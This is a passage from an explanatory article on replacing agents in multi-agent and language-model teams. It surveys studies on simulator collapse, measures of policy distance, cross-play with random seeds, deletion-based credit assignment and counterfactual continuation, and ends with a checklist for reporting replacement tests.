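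Summarising the history reduced the imitation, but this helped only when the larger model took over from the smaller. The larger model's average success rate rose from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below its rate without a swap. When the smaller model took over, a summary lowered the rate from 28.6% to 14.7% because it removed useful information or good examples. The researchers therefore propose summarising only what the weaker model wrote, and only when a stronger one takes over. With repeated swaps, this outperformed passing on the full history in all 16 comparisons.

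*The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports the same asymmetry when models change partway through a task. When a stronger model took over with a weaker model's full record, it closed only 47% of the quality gap between them for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. The stronger model did better without that record, while a weaker model taking over from a stronger one did better when it kept the stronger model's record.

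In the *TeamTR* swap, the newcomer also had to work from text written by smaller and older models. Some of its initial trouble may therefore have come from imitating its teammates, as well as from their difficulty with its messages. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

### Training with a simulated user

Developers often train a conversational agent with a second language model that plays the user. The agent later has to work with real people or other simulators, so its only teammate changes. In this case, the original teammate was already generative.

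Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, show that an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a single fixed simulator does poorly with unfamiliar simulators and with people. They attribute this to what they call simulator collapse, in which a language model playing a user tends to repeat the same typical kind of response, and the agent learns a narrow strategy that exploits it. For example, if the simulator nearly always agrees to donate after hearing a touching story, the agent has little reason to learn how to answer someone who asks where the money goes. The agent's own behaviour also becomes less varied.

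Coordination fails here for the same reason it failed for the Overcooked specialist, which had trained almost entirely with partners of one style. Yu and colleagues tested two remedies on three benchmarks covering persuasion, customer service and cooperative programming.

- Verbalized Sampling changes how the simulator picks a response. The model writes out several possible responses with a probability for each, and the simulator draws one of them. Less typical responses then come up more often. This raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% over training with a single ordinary simulator.
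- Co-Training uses a population of simulators that learn alongside the agent, so it can't settle on a strategy that exploits just one of them. The gain rose to as much as 14%.

Both remedies also kept the agent's own behaviour varied, and a study with people found similar gains. Co-Training might have failed, because agents that learn together can develop private conventions, as the jointly adapted pairs in Overcooked did. Testing with simulators from outside the population guards against mistaking such conventions for general skill.

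*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a more direct test of variety, using one simulator model at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Agents trained with the nearly deterministic version kept scoring well with it, but with GPT-4.1 as the user, their scores rose and then fell as training went on. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed this decline. Agents trained with the more random version held up much better.

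However, training with a single simulator sometimes works. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a training method for agents that must win a user's acceptance improved results with all six simulators tested. Acceptance rates rose by an average of 15.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The simulators differed greatly in how easily they accepted, and before this training, both models had acceptance rates close to zero with the strictest one.

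The quality of the simulator matters too. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model specifically to play users, with human conversations as examples and further training on 13 realistic kinds of behaviour. It then froze this model and used it to train agents in eight environments. With all nine unfamiliar user models, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, a far more general model, as the user. The comparison doesn't show whether a single frozen simulator could also match a varied population like the one in Co-Training.

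## Why the size of the shift is hard to measure

Before replacing an agent, a developer wants to know how much the substitute differs from the original and how much that difference will hurt the team's performance. The size of the difference doesn't determine the harm, as two small examples show.

Suppose two equally long corridors lead from a kitchen to its serving area, and only one cook uses them. The old cook always took the left corridor, and the new cook always takes the right. The score stays the same, even though the total variation distance between their policies at the fork is 1, the largest possible, and the new cook spends much of the game in places the old one never visited.

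Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and one agent has to hand over a key on the last step. The substitute copies the old agent for 99 steps and then keeps the key. The score falls from 1 to 0, although the distance between the two policies, averaged over the steps, is only 0.01. Even the teams' state occupancies are identical, because both teams pass through the same situations up to the final action.

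Each of the available measures leaves something out.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between action distributions | How differently the old and new agents act in the same situations | Whether the difference matters to the task | Both agents' action probabilities on a shared set of situations |
| Distance between occupancies | How far the team moves into other situations | Harmful actions that leave the situations unchanged | Games by both teams, and a rule for when two situations count as the same |
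| Change in team score | The total effect on the task | The cause, and effects that cancel out | Games by both teams under matched conditions |
| Cross-play matrix | Which separately trained policies work together | The habits that clash, and partners of types not in the matrix | Many training runs, and games for every pairing |
| Disagreement among value estimates | Situations that are unfamiliar to the remaining agents | Errors that all the estimates share | Several value networks, and games by the new team |

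### Whose situations to sample

The obvious way to compare two policies is to give both the same observations and add up the differences between their action probabilities. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$d_{ij} = \int f\big[\pi_i(a \mid o),\, \pi_j(a \mid o)\big]\, do,$$

where $f$ is some distance between distributions. The choice of $f$ already affects the answer. Take three agents with five possible actions, where agent A always picks action 1, B always picks 4 and C always picks 5. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the list of actions, is 3 between A and B but 1 between B and C. The Hellinger distance, which ignores the order of the list, is 1 for both pairs. If the actions are steering angles, the order means something. If they are buttons, someone numbered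 them arbitrarily, and the Wasserstein distance reflects the numbering. Hu, Pu and colleagues therefore train a network that translates action distributions into a shared space without such an order, and measure distances there.

Researchers can't compare two policies on every possible observation, so they sample observations that occur in the task, and these depend on who is playing. Suppose a game has 100 steps, and in recordings of the old team, the substitute would have acted differently from the old agent only at step 50. The two policies then disagree 1% of the time. But in actual play, the substitute's move at step 50 takes the team to a part of the map where the old agent would have acted differently at every later step, so the policies disagree 51% of the time. Xie and colleagues compared an old and a new language model on texts from the old team, so the divergence they measured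 could understate a disagreement like this one.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, take the situations from the new pair's games instead. Let $\pi$ be an agent, $\pi_p$ the partner it trained with and $\pi_o$ its new partner. Their similarity measure is the probability that the two partners would choose the same action,

$$S_\pi(\pi_o, \pi_p) = \Pr_{\tau \sim (\pi, \pi_o)}\big[\pi_o(\tau) = \pi_p(\tau)\big],$$

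where $\tau$ is a history from a game between $\pi$ and $\pi_o$. They trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play methods (IQL, VDN and SAD) and played 10,000 games with each of the 900 possible pairings. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.874 for IQL agents to 0.905 for SAD agents, so a straight line accounts for roughly 76–82% of the variation in scores.

This strong relationship can be consistent with the example of the key. Separately trained Hanabi agents probably differ in many ordinary moves, so harmful differences become more common along with harmless ones. A clone that fails only in rare situations might not fit the same line. The 900 pairings also involve only 30 agents, so they provide much less evidence than 900 independent results would. And the measure can't be used to forecast a score, because collecting the situations requires playing games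 with the new partner, which already reveal the score.

### The same change can cost one agent more than another

Even a perfect measure of how much a teammate has changed would leave out how sensitive the remaining agents are. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the source of a shift from its effects. They list five possible sources:

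- the distribution of starting situations
- how a situation appears to the agent
- how hardware and software carry out the agent's policy
- how one situation leads to the next
- how the task assigns rewards

Any of these can change between training and use, during ongoing learning, or both. Differences in trajectories, occupancies and scores count as effects of these changes. For the remaining agents, a new teammate changes how one situation leads to the next, and often the rewards too.

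In experiments by Wibowo and colleagues, single agents trained for 250 episodes to reach a target on a grid before one source changed. The table shows average success rates for two learning algorithms over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| Change | DQN: before / after | PPO: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles start to move | 96% / 80% | 73% / 46% |
| The agent's view shifts by one cell | 96% / 44% | 73% / 76% |

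The shifted view hurt DQN's performance far more, and the moving obstacles hurt PPO's far more, although both faced identical changes. The agents kept learning throughout, so these figures combine the initial drop in performance with the later recovery.

Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate impact of each change, which is the difference between the last score before it and the first score after it. For DQN with the shifted view, this was only −0.016. But they calculated it from a success rate averaged over the previous 50 episodes, so a single failed episode could lower that rate by at most 0.02. This smoothing hides a sudden loss, so a replacement test should also report the unsmoothed scores just after the switch.

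### Frequencies that match while the team falls apart

Comparing how often each agent takes each action can miss the change that matters most. Suppose two robots share a narrow doorway, and a light that both can see tells them who goes first. Each waits half the time, and they never collide. One robot's replacement ignores the light and waits at random half the time. Each robot still waits half the time, so the comparison shows no change. But the two now make the same choice half the time, and either both enter and block the doorway or both wait.

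A comparison that took the light into account would reveal the problem, but recordings often leave out the variable that links the agents. Wibowo and colleagues give a similar example with one agent. At first, 70% of episodes begin with the agent on the left, and the camera image is accurate. Later, only 30% begin there, but the image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, despite both changes. Only a record of true positions together with camera images would reveal the changes before the agent moves.

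For a team, the equivalent record contains each agent's actions and observations at every step. It quickly becomes too large to fill. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every situation, and most of them will never appear in a test.

### Old recordings describe the old team

Occupancy distance shows whether the team reaches new situations after the replacement. It is hard to compute when situations are long texts, because two long texts are rarely identical. A rougher measure is how much of a recording made before the replacement would still have happened after it.

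*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this for a single language model that fixes software bugs by typing commands. After each run, the experiment repeated the recorded commands to rebuild the software environment as it was 30% or 70% of the way through, then let either the same model or a different one continue from there. The two models were Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B.

After an early switch from the smaller to the larger model, only 3% of the later situations in the recording recurred. After an early switch the other way, 8% did. Much of the change for the smaller model was noise, however, because only 27% of the recorded situations recurred when it continued its own run. For the larger model, the figure was 74%. Both models ran at temperature 0, which people often assume makes a model's output repeatable. Without control runs in which each model continues its own run, a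 tester would attribute this noise to the switch.

Importance sampling can correct for the change by giving more weight to recordings that the new team would be likely to produce, but it leaves little usable data over long episodes. If a substitute would repeat the recorded action 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, independently, only 0.5% of recordings would match it from start to finish. Gonuguntla points out that with language models, the old model may also have almost no chance of writing what the new one would write.

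The same experiment shows that scores can reveal little about a shift when the task is too hard. Switching models changed 61–94% of the later actions on average, but it changed the outcome in only 5 of 358 continuations. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks without a switch, so there were few successes for a switch to undo. The outcome changed in none of the 359 control runs, so the five changes probably weren't noise.

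Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's own recorded run on the same task. The predictions were right 97–100% of the time, because nearly every run failed. In the five cases where either the prediction or the outcome was a success, the prediction was wrong every time, while always predicting failure would have been right in two.

#### Value networks that agree on a wrong answer

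Another approach uses the remaining agents' value networks and doesn't require retraining their policies. A developer trains several of these networks from different random starts and checks how much their estimates differ in the new team's games. The estimates tend to be similar where there was plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere, so large differences suggest unfamiliar situations.

But networks that learned from the same team can all make the same error. In the earlier StarCraft example, an attack was worth 8.5 points with the old teammate and −2 with the new one, although the situation before the attack looks the same with either. Five networks trained with the old teammate would all estimate its value at about 8.5, and their agreement would suggest that nothing had changed.

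### What pairing random seeds can stand in for

Cross-play avoids this problem because the agents play together, but it is hard to decide which partners to include. Real partners would come from people who wrote their own code, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether the usual method of pairing agents trained with different random seeds is good enough.

Researchers trained agents for the card game Yokai with IPPO and Other-Play, the shuffling method from the Hanabi experiments. They then varied details that published descriptions often leave unspecified, such as the type of network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. This produced 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. They excluded the eleven implementations that scored below 5 in self-play.

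| Partners | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seed | 4.889 | 4.611–5.168 |
| Different implementations | 4.849 | 4.755–4.943 |

Changing the implementation therefore lowered scores barely more than changing the seed did, though the first interval is wide enough to allow a difference of a few tenths of a point. Wolski and colleagues conclude that pairing seeds is a reasonable substitute in this case. They tested one game, one learning method and one coordination method, and all the variants came from the same group of researchers.

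Results from separate research groups have differed much more. SAD agents averaged 2.52 points in Hanabi cross-play in experiments by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, but 14.12 in those by Yu, Qiu and colleagues. Other-Play raised the score to 15.32 in the first experiments and lowered it to 11.35 in the second. The cause isn't clear, but a cross-play score evidently depends on the particular set of training runs as much as on the method.

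Agents can also rank differently when their partners were trained by other methods. Yu, Qiu and colleagues found that SAD agents scored higher than IQL agents with partners of their own type (14.12 against 13.55) but lower with partners of other types (11.32 against 12.39). VDN agents scored higher with other types than with their own (9.97 against 7.70). A generative substitute may differ from the team far more than one learning method differs from another, so scores between seeds are even weaker evidence of how well the team will play with it.

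#### How a few bad runs can dominate the average

Cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values instead of a single average, so a handful of seeds may miss a whole cluster. Pairing every seed with every other one also counts bad runs many times. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies, and 18 of the 28 possible pairs included at least one of them. To get valid confidence intervals, Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing within an implementation. Only more training runs would have helped, not more games between the same policies, and each run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

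### Deleting an agent is different from replacing it

Developers of language-model teams sometimes estimate an agent's contribution by deleting its message, letting the other agents finish, and comparing the scores. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this comparison does not measure the value of what the agent wrote.

Suppose one agent writes a plan and another solves the problem. The planner is equally likely to write either of two plans. The team succeeds 80% of the time with the better plan, 60% with the worse one and 50% with no plan. Compared with the planner's average success rate of 70%, the better plan scores +10 points and the worse one −10. Compared with deleting the plan, they score +30 and +10. Both scores are 20 points higher because the comparison is now with a prompt without a plan, which the solver never normally sees.

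For a later agent $j$, let $P_{\text{with}}$ be the distribution of texts it reads when the message is present and $P_{\text{without}}$ the distribution after deletion. Let $V_j$ be the average final reward that follows a given text. The bias is

$$B_j = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{with}}}[V_j] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{without}}}[V_j],$$

and it satisfies

$$|B_j| \le (\max V_j - \min V_j)\; \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{with}}, P_{\text{without}}).$$

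If agent $j$ reads the message word for word, the distance on the right is at least 1 minus the probability that the first agent would have written nothing. Agents almost never write nothing, so the distance is close to 1. More runs would measure the 50% in the example more precisely, but the 20-point error would remain because the definition of $B_j$ doesn't include the number of runs. The error is the same for both plans, so it doesn't change their order. But it can differ between agents, so it distorts comparisons of their contributions.

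A large shift can still have no effect on the reward. Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in a three-agent team on 150 maths problems, then looked more closely at the 75 where that message had the most influence on the final answer. In 23 of these, all the sampled messages had led to the same success rate, mostly because the team always solved the problem or never did. Deletion made no difference in 22 of those 23 problems, but it did in 49 of the other 52. Across those 52, the average bias was only +0.02 because positive and negative values largely cancelled, while the average absolute bias was 0.20. Each estimate rests on a small number of runs, so part of that 0.20 is probably noise.

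#### Replacing one message and running the rest

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. It goes back to the point where an agent was about to write, samples several messages the agent could have written, and lets the rest of the team finish several times after each. A message's value is its average result minus the average result of the other messages.

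This gives an unbiased estimate only if the recorded text is the complete state of the system, so that nothing outside it affects what happens next. A team that communicates only through recorded messages meets this condition. Tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next must also be in the record, or the system must draw them afresh from the correct distribution. If an agent has changed an external database that nobody can restore, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In Gonuguntla's experiment, the text alone would not have been enough, and rebuilding the software environment supplied the rest of the state.

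Chen and colleagues checked the estimates on a two-agent team built from Qwen3-4B with fixed weights. They ranked four alternative messages at each decision point and compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per message.

| Method | Average rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Learned critic | 0.29 |
| C3 with 4 continuations per message | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 continuations | 0.73 |

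The first two figures cover 79 of the 100 decision points set aside for testing, since the other 21 had no ranking to compare. The critic was a network that predicts a message's value from the text, trained on C3's runs from 400 other decision points. Once trained, it needs no further runs, so it takes less compute to use. Training it on four times as much data didn't close the gap.

C3 is less reliable for early messages in long chains. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and ranked the first agent's messages with each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent chain but only 0.01 in the ten-agent chain. The first of the ten agents only restates the problem, and its wording hardly affected the result, so there was little difference between its messages to measure.

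The study used this procedure to assign credit, but it could also test a replacement. If each agent writes only once, the old and new models can both write a message at the same point, and the unchanged teammates can continue from each message. The difference in average results is the effect of the replacement from that point on. If the agent writes several times, the new model has to write all the later messages as well. Neither comparison measures how well the teammates could do after adapting.

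### Equal totals from different individuals

A team's score can also stay the same while its members behave differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. The researchers tested nine models, selected Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the human average, and put a copy of it in every position. Players had individual payoffs rather than a shared reward, so the study is evidence about measurement, not about a team with one substitute.

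The simulated group reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, but the spread between players was often much too small. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players.

| Network | People: average / spread | Model: average / spread |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 / 0.170 | 0.291 / 0.069 |
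| Regular grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 / 0.209 | 0.238 / 0.047 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 / 0.158 | 0.314 / 0.148 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 / 0.209 | 0.361 / 0.089 |

In the last row, the averages differ by 0.04, but the people varied more than twice as much as the copies of the model. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared both groups with hypothetical players who all cooperate at random at the average human rate. On the grid with changing neighbours, these random players matched the distribution of human behaviour slightly better than the language model (Wasserstein distance 0.125 against 0.136), though they had the advantage of starting with the correct average.

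The model also responded to its neighbours differently from human players. On the fixed grid, the probability that a player who had just cooperated would cooperate again differed from the human figure by about 0.4 on average. Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the responses to neighbours still didn't match.

When a player is replaced, these details matter more than the total. An average cooperation rate of 30% could mean that everyone cooperates 30% of the time, or that three players in ten always cooperate and the rest never do. Replacing any player in the first group has a similar effect, while in the second group the effect depends on whether the player was one of the three who cooperate.

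### How many tests a full answer takes

Splitting a loss between the substitute and mismatch requires knowing the best score the remaining agents could reach by adapting. The usual method is to hold the substitute fixed and retrain the others, but training may not reach that score. Suppose a team scores 100 before a replacement, 60 afterwards and 80 after retraining. The 20 points regained are attributed to mismatch and the 20 still missing to the substitute. If better training could have reached 90, mismatch accounted for 30 points and the substitute for 10. Apart from sampling error, the retrained score can only be too low, so this method understates mismatch.

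The number of possible teams adds to the work of measuring the shift. With five seats and one candidate replacement for each, there are $2^5 - 1 = 31$ ways to replace at least one agent. With three candidates per seat, the number rises to $4^5 - 1 = 1{,}023$, because each seat has four options, including the original agent.

| Seats replaced | One candidate per seat | Three candidates per seat |
|---|---|---|
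| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 270 |
| 4 | 5 | 405 |
| 5 | 1 | 243 |

Playing games with all 1,023 teams may be feasible, but retraining the remaining original agents would be much harder. At least one original agent remains in 780 of these teams, and retraining all of them once would take a single processor about 290 days at nine hours per team, the longest training time in Yokai. Testing only the 15 single replacements takes much less computation, but as in the majority game, they can all look harmless even if three replacements together ruin the result.

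### What a replacement test should report

A useful report would let a reader separate noise, the substitute's own weakness and mismatch. It would include the following measurements:

- the scores of the original team, the changed team and a control team that went through the same procedure without a replacement, with the unsmoothed scores just after the switch
- the score of the substitute with its own teammates, if it has any
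- results for each seat and each combination tested, with the number of combinations left out
- the spread across independent training runs, with the number of runs stated separately from the number of games
- the score after the remaining agents retrain with the substitute fixed, described as a lower limit on what they could achieve
- action differences measured on both the old team's situations and the new team's, including how the agents' actions go together
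- the behaviour of each member, since the total may hide a change
- which agents, if any, kept learning after the replacement

If the budget is too small to test every combination, testing should start with the control team and every single-seat replacement, followed by a random sample of larger combinations. Retraining can then focus on the combinations with the largest losses, with new games to confirm that those losses weren't due to chance.
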